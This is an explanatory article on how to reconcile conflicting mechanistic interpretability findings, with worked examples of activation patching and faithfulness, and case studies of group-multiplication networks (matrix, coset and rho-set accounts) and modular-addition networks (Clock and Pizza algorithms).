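# Reconciling conflicting interpretability findings across models, checkpoints and methods

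## What a mechanistic claim asserts and how two claims can conflict

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Training automatically sets the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, so its engineers do not know what procedure it ends up with. Researchers examine the network's internals, change parts of them and observe how its behaviour changes. They publish mechanistic claims, which are statements that particular parts of a network produce a particular behaviour in a particular way.

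Mechanistic claims often disagree. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right but not comparable, because their experimental methods differed. To choose between two conflicting claims or combine them, we first need to know exactly what each one asserts, which requires some vocabulary.

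### Inside a transformer

Most of the work concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, it keeps a vector, or long list of numbers, called the residual stream. Each part of the network computes something from the current stream and adds the result back to it. The final stream is therefore the sum of the token's original vector and everything the parts have added, so researchers can split a model's computation into contributions from individual parts (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). A last step turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

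Attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers both add to each token's vector. An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a weight for that token and each earlier one, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those tokens. An MLP layer works on each token separately. It expands the token's vector into a longer one, applies a nonlinear function such as setting negative numbers to zero, and compresses the result back to the original length. Barez and colleagues associate MLP layers with transforming information and retrieving facts. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model that many of these studies examine, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by an MLP layer, for a total of 144 heads.

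A component is any part of a model that researchers can intervene on, such as a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. A circuit is a set of components, together with the connections between them, that researchers say carries out a behaviour.

"The model" can refer to many different sets of weights. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Training also depends on a seed, a number that fixes the random starting weights and, usually, the order of the training data, so models that differ only in seed end up with different weights. The research group EleutherAI released its Pythia models with 154 checkpoints per training run. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained models from nine more seeds at each of five sizes. Accuracy was mostly similar across seeds, but individual answers differed. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, agreement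 with the original seed settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. There is little reason to assume that two models share a circuit if they answer the same questions differently.

### Measuring what a component does

An invented network, small enough to check by hand, shows how the standard measurements work. It has two attention heads, A and B, and one MLP layer, and each outputs a single number. The MLP layer adds the outputs of A and B and subtracts 5; if the result is negative, it outputs 0 instead. The behaviour to explain is the network's preference for "Rome" over "Paris" as the next word, measured as the "Rome" logit minus the "Paris" logit. This difference equals A's output plus the MLP layer's output. B affects it only through the MLP layer.

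On the clean input, "The Colosseum is in", A and B both output 4. The MLP layer outputs 4 + 4 − 5 = 3, and the logit difference is 4 + 3 = 7. On a corrupted input, "The building is in", A outputs 0, B outputs 2, the MLP layer outputs 0, and the logit difference is 0.

Ablation means replacing a component's output to measure how much the behaviour weakens. Three replacements are common, and they have different effects when applied to head B. Setting B to zero turns off the MLP layer and removes 3 of the 7 points. Setting B to its average over the two inputs, which is 3, removes only 1 point. Setting B to its value on the corrupted input, which is 2, removes 2 points.

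The last of these is also an example of activation patching, in which researchers copy a component's activity from one input's run into another's. Barez and colleagues define the effect of a set of components S on an input x as

effect(S, x) = m(x) − m(x with the activity of S replaced),

where m is the behavioural metric, here the logit difference. Researchers can also patch in the other direction, copying clean values into the corrupted run to see what they restore. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the two directions noising and denoising, and they warn that one is not the mirror image of the other.

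| Component | Clean output | Corrupted output | Drop from noising | Rise from denoising | Gradient estimate of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 4 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Head B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MLP layer | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Corrupting head B (noising) causes a drop of 2 points, but restoring it alone (denoising) has no effect, because A is still at its corrupted value and the MLP layer stays inactive. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this pattern to an AND gate, which needs both of its inputs. Where either of two components is enough on its own, as in an OR gate, noising them one at a time misses both, while denoising either one reveals its effect. The drops from noising in the table add up to 12 points, although there are only 7 to lose, because A and B act partly through the MLP layer. The size of an effect therefore can't be read as a component's share of the behaviour.

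Patching every component one at a time is slow in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which is the slope of the metric with respect to each component's output. It multiplies this slope by the difference between the component's clean and corrupted outputs. For head A in the invented network, the slope on the clean input is 2 (1 directly and 1 through the MLP layer) and the difference is 4, so the estimate is 8. The true effect is 7, because the MLP layer is inactive once A falls below 1 and the slope drops to 1. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of connections between components in the same way. EAP-IG refines EAP by averaging slopes taken at several points between the corrupted and the clean input. In the example, A's slope averaged over the whole range from 0 to 4, with B held at 4, is 1.75, and 1.75 × 4 gives the correct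 7.

Faithfulness measures how well a whole circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when researchers ablate everything outside it. A common version divides the logit difference that remains after ablation by the full model's logit difference. Suppose someone proposes that A and the MLP layer are the circuit, leaving B out. The same circuit in the same network then has a faithfulness of 6/7, or 86%, with B at its average, 71% with B at its corrupted value, and 57% with B at zero.

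Real circuits show the same sensitivity. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that any such ablation requires: how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate components or connections, what value to substitute, at which tokens, in which direction, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything else. They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two made the same six choices.

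A circuit can score highly and still fail to reproduce the model's mistakes, which it should also make if it is the model's procedure. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) checked circuits separately on the questions a model gets right and on those it gets wrong. Many of the circuits closely matched the model's correct answers but failed to reproduce most of its errors.

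### The six parts of a claim

A full mechanistic claim specifies six things: the model and checkpoint, the inputs, the behavioural metric, the intervention, the components, and the algorithm attributed to them. For the invented network, a full claim would be that, at the end of training and on these two inputs, the preference for Rome over Paris falls when corrupted values replace the outputs of A, B and the MLP layer, because the MLP layer adds to A's push towards Rome only when A and B are both strong. Published claims usually shorten this to something like "A and B drive the MLP layer", and later disputes are often about the parts left out.

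Patching results depend on the inputs, because patching shows only which components handle the difference between the clean and the corrupted text. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, copying activations from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, while copying from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence locates the ones that store the language. The choice of examples within a task can matter as much. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on different variants of one task can share few connections and do badly on each other's examples. A model may handle different examples of "the same task" in different ways.

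In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) treats the inputs and interventions as part of what a study estimates. Each reported score is an average over a stated population of inputs and a stated population of interventions, so changing either population changes the claim. Asiaee compares a small network that classifies handwritten digits with simplified versions of it, by swapping internal values between pairs of images and checking whether the original and the simplified network still agree. One simplified version agreed with the original on 98% of trials when each value had a one-in-ten chance of being swapped, but on only 56% when the chance was one in two. The choice of metric made a detectable difference only when swaps were more frequent. Counting disagreements then gave a score of 0.67, while comparing the full output probabilities gave 0.58, a gap too large to be explained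 by sampling error. The effect of method is therefore a matter of degree, and two studies that use different metrics do not necessarily measure different things.

Naming components also commits a researcher to a way of dividing the network. Heads and neurons are the obvious units because they are in the architecture, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations may spread over several layers. A claim about "head 5" can therefore be accurate and still describe only part of the real unit.

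The algorithm is the hardest part to establish. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal relevance (changing a component changes the behaviour) from causal role (what the component does). Corrupting head B lowers the score by 2 points, so B is causally relevant, but this result is equally consistent with two roles. B could supply evidence for Rome, or it could help to switch on the MLP layer. If B supplied independent evidence, restoring it alone in the denoising experiment should raise the score by 2, but the score does not change.

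Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) formalize this kind of check in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*. They require each step of a proposed algorithm to match the corresponding step inside the network on nearly all inputs, and the network's output to stay the same when the proposed step replaces the real one. They also test the steps in sequence, since small errors can add up. Matching the final output is not enough, because different procedures can produce the same answers.

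### Five kinds of disagreement

Two claims can differ in any of the six parts, and what follows from the difference depends on which part it is.

Findings that seem to conflict often come from studies of different models, checkpoints, seeds or inputs. Suppose one team finds that head 5 copies names in a model trained from seed 1, and another finds that head 5 does not copy names in a model trained from seed 2. Both can be right. Training starts from random weights, so nothing makes head 5 in one model the counterpart of head 5 in the other. The two findings contradict only the assumption that either would generalise across seeds.

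Two claims can also be about the same object but use different measurements. One team sets an MLP layer's output to zero and the model loses the behaviour; another sets it to its average and the behaviour doesn't change. Both results are correct because they measure the effects of different interventions, as with the three ablations of head B. They conflict when both teams report their result as "how important the layer is".

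Some disputes arise because two teams use the same word with different meanings. Suppose they disagree about whether a layer "stores" capital cities. One team means that a simple classifier can read the capital off the layer's activity, and the other means that ablating the layer makes the model forget it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, see this as a general problem, since "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" refer to different measured quantities in different papers. They recommend that each paper name the exact quantity it estimates and the interventions it concerns, which would probably resolve the dispute over capital cities.

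Claims may also describe different levels of detail. One team reports that a model sorts a list by repeatedly picking the smallest remaining item, and another reports that heads 3 and 9 attend to the smallest remaining number. Those heads could easily be how the model picks each item. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that an algorithm can stay much the same during training while the components that carry it out change. A study of components may therefore report change where a study of algorithms reports stability, and both can be correct.

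The remaining conflicts are true contradictions. If one team reports that head 7 raises the score of the correct answer and another reports that it lowers it, in the same checkpoint and with the same prompts, metric and ablation, at least one of them is wrong. Whether two different numbers contradict each other also depends on how precise they are. Asiaee measured five circuits of between 3 and 13 heads for one task in GPT-2 Small. Their scores ran from 0.959 to 0.972, and the more conservative of two error margins was about 0.07 either way, far too wide to rank them. Contradictions about algorithms can be harder to resolve, because more than one explanation may fit the evidence and the agreed criteria equally well, which is called non-identifiability.

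Readers can sort a disagreement into one of these kinds only if the papers state what they did and what they assumed. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked ten interpretability papers for the assumptions that would justify their causal conclusions, such as the assumption that patching a component does not activate a backup elsewhere in the network. None had a section stating these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. They chose the papers by hand, so the count is weak evidence of how common the omission is across the field. The omission still matters, because a good faithfulness score shows that an explanation is consistent with the model, but concluding that the explanation is the right one requires further assumptions.

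There are three main ways to draw a joint conclusion from conflicting claims. Greedy conflict resolution accepts the best-supported claim, then goes through the rest in order of support and accepts each one that does not contradict those already accepted. Weighting by reliability averages the claims or takes a vote among them, giving more weight to sources that are more precise or more often right. Joint modelling fits one statistical model to all the findings, with terms for the differences between models, checkpoints and methods.

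## Group multiplication: two explanations of the same small network

Two teams trained the same kind of small network on group multiplication and reported that it had learned different algorithms. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and concluded that it sorts its inputs into classes called cosets. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, then found structure in the weights that both teams had missed. This structure makes most of the two teams' observations compatible.

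### The task

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third. The rule must be associative, one member (the identity) must leave every member unchanged, and every member must have an inverse that undoes it. The main example here is S5, the group of all 120 permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects. If five people sit in five numbered seats, a permutation specifies which seat each person moves to. The product xy means carrying out y first and then x, and it usually differs from yx.

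The network receives x and y and must pick xy from 120 possible answers. It has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Each neuron takes a number for x from one list and a number for y from another, adds them, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise (the ReLU function). It then multiplies this output by each of the 120 weights in a third list and adds each result to the score of the corresponding answer. The network picks the answer with the highest score. Training uses only some of the 14,400 possible pairs. The network first memorises those and much later starts to get the others right too, a delayed jump called grokking. The dispute is about what the three lists contain and how the neurons' outputs combine.

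Cosets come from subgroups, which are smaller groups inside a group. The 24 permutations that leave the person in seat 5 in place form a subgroup of S5. The other 96 fall into four more sets of 24, according to where they send that person. These five sets are the subgroup's cosets. Permutations also sort into five sets of 24 by which seat they fill seat 1 from, and these are cosets of the subgroup that leaves seat 1 alone. (Mathematicians call the first kind left cosets and the second kind right cosets.)

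A representation assigns a matrix ρ(g) to every member g of a group so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the members: ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). For S5, the obvious choice is the set of 5×5 matrices that shuffle five coordinates. Shuffling never changes the sum of the coordinates, so this representation splits into a one-dimensional part, which every permutation leaves unchanged, and a four-dimensional part. The four-dimensional part does not split any further, which makes it an irreducible representation, or irrep. S5 has seven irreps. The trivial irrep assigns 1 to every permutation. The sign irrep assigns +1 to permutations that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number. The four-dimensional part described above is the standard irrep, and multiplying it by the sign gives the sign-standard irrep, which also has four dimensions. The remaining three have five,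 five and six dimensions.

### The matrix account

In the algorithm Chughtai and colleagues proposed, the network first looks up the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y) for one or more irreps. The hidden layer multiplies them to get ρ(xy). For each candidate answer z, the last layer computes the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹). If z is the right answer, this product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. With the 5×5 shuffling matrices, for instance, the trace is the number of people who end up where they started, so it is 5 only if nobody has moved.

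The evidence came mainly from one S5 network, which used only the standard and sign irreps. These two accounted for nearly all the variation in the input lists and about 94% of the variation in the output weights. Their traces explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores, and keeping only that part of the scores reduced the network's loss (the error measure that training reduces) by 70%. The researchers could also recover the matrices ρ(xy) almost exactly from the hidden layer's activity. Removing the standard irrep's ρ(xy) from that activity raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing, while removing the parts that depended on x alone or y alone made no difference.

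The weak point in Chughtai and colleagues' explanation is the multiplication step. Each neuron can only add two numbers and set negative results to zero. They worked out how such neurons could multiply only for one-dimensional irreps, where the matrices are single numbers. For the standard irrep, they inferred that the neurons multiply from the presence of the product, which accounted for only 11.3% of the variation in the relevant neurons' activity.

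They also found, but could not explain, that across 50 random seeds networks learned the standard irrep much more often than the sign-standard irrep. Both irreps have four dimensions, and the sign-standard irrep gives better performance for weights of a given total size.

### The coset account

Stander and colleagues noticed that the lists inside a neuron contain only a few distinct values and are constant on cosets. For example, one neuron from their paper, described in terms of seats, can be read as checking whether xy moves the person in seat 5 to seat 1. It gives the five seats the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. From x, it takes the value of the seat whose occupant x moves to seat 1. From y, it takes minus the value of the seat to which y moves the person in seat 5. If these are the same seat, xy moves that person to seat 1 and the two numbers cancel.

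If y sends the person to seat 3 and x fills seat 1 from seat 2, the sum is 2 − 0 = 2. The neuron fires, which rules out every answer that takes seat 5 to seat 1. If x fills seat 1 from seat 4 instead, the sum is −2 and the neuron does not fire, although those answers are still wrong. Stander and colleagues propose that additional neurons with other values, such as the same values with reversed signs, make up for the lost information. Checking all 25 pairs of seats identifies the product.

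Evidence from many networks supported this account. In 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on S6, the permutations of six objects, more than 99.2% of neurons had activations that varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than across all inputs. For most of these neurons, the variation within cosets was less than a millionth of the total. Removing the neurons without this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks.

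They also argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits the coset explanation equally well. If the network counts the cosets that contain both xy and z, it counts the positions on which the two permutations agree, which is exactly the trace of the 5×5 matrix for xy followed by the inverse of z. Either algorithm would therefore produce scores that follow the trace. They used the output weights to tell the two algorithms apart. The output weights of neurons tied to the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4%, but the correlation was about zero for neurons tied to different subgroups of the same family, even though such neurons often share an irrep. Apart from the sign irrep, they found no evidence that the hidden layer multiplies matrices.

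Wu and colleagues point out that many sets of values cancel when the seats match, and that some of these would make a poor network, for example one in which the values for most mismatches also sum to nearly zero. The account specifies only that a neuron's output weights are lower for answers inside its coset, and it omits the bias, a constant that the network adds to each answer's score.

The coset explanation also doesn't show why each neuron uses a single irrep. The values 5, 3, 1, −1 and −3 would sort permutations into the same cosets and cancel in the same cases as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. But five values belong purely to the standard irrep only if they sum to 0. The first set sums to 5, so it also contains the trivial irrep. Trained networks don't mix irreps in this way.

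### Rho-sets

The missing structure is a set of vectors that each matrix of an irrep only rearranges, which Wu and colleagues call a rho-set (after ρ). For the standard irrep, the smallest useful rho-set has five vectors, one per seat, spread evenly over a sphere in four dimensions. A permutation that sends seat 5 to seat 3 also moves the fifth vector onto the third. The equivalent for S4, the permutations of four objects, fits in three dimensions, and the researchers extracted its vectors, the four corners of a tetrahedron, directly from a trained network's weights.

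In their account, each input list in a neuron has the form

f(g) = a · ρ(g)b,

where b is a vector from a rho-set and a is a fixed direction. In words, the neuron moves b as g dictates and measures how far the result points along a. Such a list has both of the properties that the earlier teams observed. Since ρ(g)b is always one of the five vectors, f takes at most five values, one for each coset. And since f is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(g), it belongs to a single irrep.

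The reverse is also true, so the two observations match exactly. Suppose a list f is constant on each of the k cosets of some subgroup, so that k numbers describe it completely. In a k-dimensional space with one axis per coset, every g permutes the axes, and f(g) is the number belonging to the axis where the first one lands. This space splits into irreps, so f splits into a sum with one term per irrep. If f belongs to a single irrep, only that irrep's term remains, and it has the form a · ρ(g)b, where b is the projection of the first axis's unit vector onto that irrep's part of the space. Each g permutes the projections of all the axes' unit vectors in the same way as it permutes the axes, so these projections form a rho-set.

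Neither property is enough by itself. The list 5, 3, 1, −1, −3 is constant on cosets but mixes two irreps. The trace of the standard irrep belongs to one irrep, but it reaches its maximum only at the identity, so it is not constant on cosets. For a single input list, the new account only combines the two older observations. It adds a description of how the lists and the neurons work together.

A full circuit has at least one neuron for every ordered pair (b, b′) of vectors in the rho-set, including pairs of a vector with itself, and all of them share the same direction a. The neuron takes b · ρ(x)a from x and −a · ρ(y)b′ from y, and its output weight for answer z is −b · ρ(z)b′. Because x and y only shuffle the rho-set, relabelling the vectors leaves the sum over all pairs unchanged, and the total score becomes

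score(z) = −Σ b · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′ × ReLU[a · (b − b′)].

The inputs and the answer now appear only in the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when z = xy.

The earlier seat values show why the right answer gets the highest score. Take five vectors of length 1, and choose a so that they measure 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 along it. For the right answer, nobody moves. The pairs with b = b′ would lower its score the most, but the ReLU sets them to zero, and the remaining pairs add up to a score of 10. For a wrong answer, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ moves some people to other seats, and each move to a seat with a higher value lowers the score by 1.25 times the rise. If anyone moves down, someone else has to move up, so every wrong answer scores less than 10. The best wrong answer swaps the people in two seats with neighbouring values and scores 7.5, which is 2.5 below the right answer for all 14,400 pairs of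 inputs. Wu and colleagues prove that for the standard irrep of S5 the right answer gets the highest score for any direction a.

This also partly explains which irreps networks learn. A full circuit needs one neuron for each ordered pair of elements in the rho-set, so the number of neurons is the square of the rho-set's size.

| Irrep of S5 | Dimensions | Smallest rho-set | Neurons for a full circuit |
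|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 5 | 25 |
| First five-dimensional | 5 | 6 | 36 |
| Sign-standard | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| Second five-dimensional | 5 | 12 | 144 |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | 20 | 400 |

The sign irrep needs even fewer neurons, because a special circuit handles it with two. Wu and colleagues report that the ranking by circuit size matches how often Chughtai and colleagues found networks learning each irrep, from sign and standard, the most common, to the six-dimensional irrep, which none of the 50 networks learned. The match is looser in the middle. The original paper describes the sign-standard irrep and both five-dimensional irreps as about equally common, but a full circuit for one of the five-dimensional irreps would need more neurons than the network has, so networks that learned it must have used less than a full circuit.

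### Interventions that could not tell the accounts apart

Besides observing their networks, Stander and colleagues changed them to test predictions of the coset account, and the predictions were correct. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, that group's only subgroups are itself and the identity, so the coset account cannot apply.

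| Change to the network | Accuracy on S5, Stander and colleagues | Accuracy on addition modulo 53, Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both embeddings | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of the left one only | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
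| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The embeddings are the first of the two layers of weights that produce a neuron's input lists. Every change had an effect in the same direction on both groups, but the effects differ in size, partly because the second team trained for fewer steps and so started from a higher loss.

The absolute-value result had seemed the most distinctive. Stander and colleagues found that replacing the ReLU with the absolute value reduced the loss, called this very strange, and noted that the matrix account did not predict it. The rho-set formula explains it. The ReLU of a number is half the number plus half its absolute value, and the first halves cancel when summed over all the pairs. Switching to the absolute value therefore roughly doubles the scores, which lowers the loss by making an already accurate network more confident. The interventions could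 have refuted the coset account, but passing them was weak support for it, because a network with a different algorithm also passes.

### Compact proofs

Wu and colleagues wanted a test that rewards an explanation for being complete, so they used compact proofs, a method that one of them, Jason Gross, had introduced with other colleagues. A compact proof uses an explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy for a particular network in less time than trying every input would take. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for checking any mechanistic explanation, however researchers arrived at it, because it measures both accuracy and simplicity.

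A program called a verifier carries out the proof in four steps. First, it builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Second, it calculates how far the right answer's score leads the others in that network. Third, it calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Finally, it counts the input pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible difference, since the real network must get those right. In the seat example the lead is 2.5, so the real network is certain to be correct wherever the error in the right answer's score plus the largest error in a wrong answer's score is less than 2.5.

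The guarantee holds even if the explanation is false. A bad explanation produces an idealised network that does not closely resemble the real one, so the guaranteed accuracy drops towards 0%. Researchers call a bound of 0% vacuous because it is true of every network.

The rho-set account saves time because the lead is the same for every pair of inputs, so the verifier needs to run the idealised network only once. For a group with n members, the verifier takes time proportional to n², compared with n³ for trying every pair of inputs.

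The researchers trained 100 networks on S5. Checking every input took a mean of 2.20 seconds and gave the true accuracy, which averaged 100%. The rho-set verifier took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4% accuracy on average. The coset verifier guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network.

The 50.4% averages two very different groups. About half the networks got a bound near 100%, and the other half got 0%. On inspection, 45 of the 100 did not fit the account, either because the direction a varied from neuron to neuron or because some of the pairs (b, b′) were missing. The mean bound among the 55 that did fit was 91.7%. These 55 produce the entire overall average (0.55 × 91.7 = 50.4), so the account guarantees essentially nothing about the other 45. The 55 were also selected for meeting conditions that the proof depends on. Their mean bound is good evidence that the account is nearly complete where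 those conditions hold, but they hold in only about half of the networks.

The account was less successful for other groups, failing to fit 48% of the networks trained on S4 and 78% of those trained on A5, the group of even permutations of five objects. Yet every network the team examined had both of the older properties, so the first two teams' separate observations generalise better than the explanation that combines them.

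Wu and colleagues warn against reading too much into the coset account's 0%. There is no formal rule for translating an informal explanation into a verifier. Where the coset account leaves something unspecified, their verifier uses worst-case assumptions, and they accept that some of these may have been harsher than necessary. A vacuous bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, even though a high bound is strong evidence for one. The 0% does show that nobody has yet turned the coset account, as published, into a guarantee.

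The run times also leave out the work of finding the explanation. For each network, the researchers ran their search several times and kept the version with the best bound. People still write the verifiers by hand, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to using compact proofs on larger models.

### Follow-up work

The disagreement over whether the network multiplies matrices is partly about what the phrase means, as was the earlier one over whether a layer "stores" capital cities. Shutman, Louidor and Tessler (2025), in *Learning words in groups*, argue that networks trained on group multiplication do in effect multiply matrices, in the style of Volker Strassen's algorithm, which needs fewer multiplications than the textbook method. They worked mostly with a variant in which hidden neurons multiply their inputs in pairs, then checked that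 an ordinary network behaves similarly. This need not contradict Stander and colleagues, who did not find a matrix product in the hidden layer. A linear map can read ρ(xy) off the whole layer, as Chughtai and colleagues showed, even though no single neuron computes one of its entries.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove, in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, that for any finite group, training from random weights drives each neuron to a single irrep (together with its mirror image, if it has one). This supports the observation that each neuron uses one irrep. They also prove that the neuron's three lists line up in the way Wu and colleagues had observed. The proof is for an idealised form of training on the complete multiplication table, with neurons that square their input instead of applying a ReLU. It does not require the neurons' vectors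 to come from a rho-set, so it supports the account's claim about irreps but does not prove its claim about cosets.

Their experiments also suggest that the preference for small circuits is not universal. In networks trained on S4, irreps with more dimensions were learned more often, apparently because random starting weights contain more of them.

Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, tested what a network's input layer must contain to learn S5. When they confined the layer to the 16 dimensions of one four-dimensional irrep, the network generalised after a median of 150 training steps, compared with 64,050 for an unrestricted network. When they confined it to a five-dimensional set of coset patterns, the network reached only 1.7% accuracy, but with a completed, 17-dimensional set it reached 100%. The failure with five dimensions probably does not count against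 the coset account, because five dimensions are only enough for the cosets of a single subgroup. The account uses all 25 pairs of seats, whose patterns span exactly 17 dimensions.

The standard and sign-standard irreps are equally good by Jeong and colleagues' criteria, yet all 20 of their unrestricted networks learned the standard one, for reasons they list as unknown. The difference between 25 and 100 neurons is an obvious candidate. Starting weights are a less likely one, since both irreps have the same number of dimensions. The result is easy to reverse. At the start of training, about 13% of a random input layer lies in the dimensions of each irrep. When the researchers raised the sign-standard irrep's share to 18%, all five networks they tried learned it instead.

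## Modular addition: two algorithms or one

Addition modulo n wraps around when it reaches n, as the hours do on a clock, so with n = 12, 10 + 3 = 1. Small networks learn to do it perfectly, but researchers disagree about how. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) described a network that adds angles on a circle. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named that algorithm the Clock and reported that other networks use a different one, the Pizza. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and concluded that both kinds use the same algorithm. The first two findings are compatible because they concern different networks, but the third contradicts the second.

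### Numbers on a circle

The network receives two numbers, a and b, and gives a logit to every candidate answer c from 0 to n − 1. Its first layer, the embedding, turns each number into a vector. After training, these vectors often arrange the numbers in circles. On a circle of frequency k, the number a sits at

(cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/n.

Each step from one number to the next covers k/n of a full turn. With n = 59 and k = 1, the numbers go round the circle in their usual order. With k = 2 they go round twice, so the nearest neighbours of 0 are 29 and 30.

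Networks use several circles at once. Nanda and colleagues' main network, a one-layer transformer with n = 113, relied on frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Removing these five left it performing no better than chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

### The Clock and the Pizza, step by step

The Clock has three steps at each frequency:

1. Place a and b on the circle.
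2. Add their angles, using the identities cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and sin w(a+b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
3. Give each candidate c the score cos w(a+b−c), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

The network then adds up the scores from all its frequencies. In Nanda and colleagues' network, this formula explained 95% of the variation in the logits. Replacing the real logits with the formula's values reduced the loss on unseen pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

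Step 2 requires the network to multiply a value that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do this, because it multiplies information from one token by a weight that depends on others. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained some transformers with constant attention, which gives every token the same weight and so can only add. These networks still learned the task, with n = 59, by the Pizza algorithm:

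1. Place a and b on the circle, as before.
2. Take the midpoint between them, which is cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).
3. Double the midpoint's angle to get |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × (cos w(a+b), sin w(a+b)). Absolute values are enough for this, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and ReLU neurons can easily compute them.
4. Give each candidate c the score |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos w(a+b−c).

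The name comes from step 2. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, so each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc.

The two scores differ only by the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which is the midpoint's distance from the centre. This factor makes the Pizza unreliable when a and b are nearly opposite each other. For example, when n = 59, a = 0 and b = 29, the two numbers are almost opposite at frequency 1, and the factor is cos(29π/59), or about 0.03. At frequency 2 they are neighbours, and the factor is about 1.00. The table shows how far the right answer, 29, leads the best wrong answer.

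| | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza factor | 0.027 | 0.999 | |
| Lead in the Pizza | 0.00015 | 0.0057 | 0.023 |
| Lead in the Clock | 0.0057 | 0.0057 | 0.028 |
| Best wrong answers | 28 and 30 | 0 and 58 | 28 and 30 |

Frequency 2 also has weak pairs. For a = 0 and b = 15, its factor is 0.03, while frequency 1's is 0.70. The Clock benefits from a second frequency because answers that are neighbours on one circle are further apart on another. The Pizza, however, needs several frequencies just to cover all pairs. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a Pizza network's embedding, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, while a Clock network with three circles still got every answer right.

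### Two metrics for telling them apart

Zhong and colleagues turned the differences between the formulas into two metrics. One, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in a's vector and in b's vector. It is the average cosine similarity of the two gradients, where 1 means they point the same way. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two vectors, so its gradients are identical. In the Clock, the effect of changing a depends on b, so the gradients generally differ.

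Distance irrelevance measures how much the logit of the right answer depends on a − b. It is the standard deviation of that logit over all pairs with the same a − b, averaged over the values of a − b and divided by the logit's standard deviation over all pairs. A value near 0 means that a − b largely determines the logit, as in the Pizza algorithm.

*The Clock and the Pizza* reports a gradient symmetricity of 99.4% and a distance irrelevance of 0.17 for its example network with constant attention, and 33.4% and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention. When only one circle was kept at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

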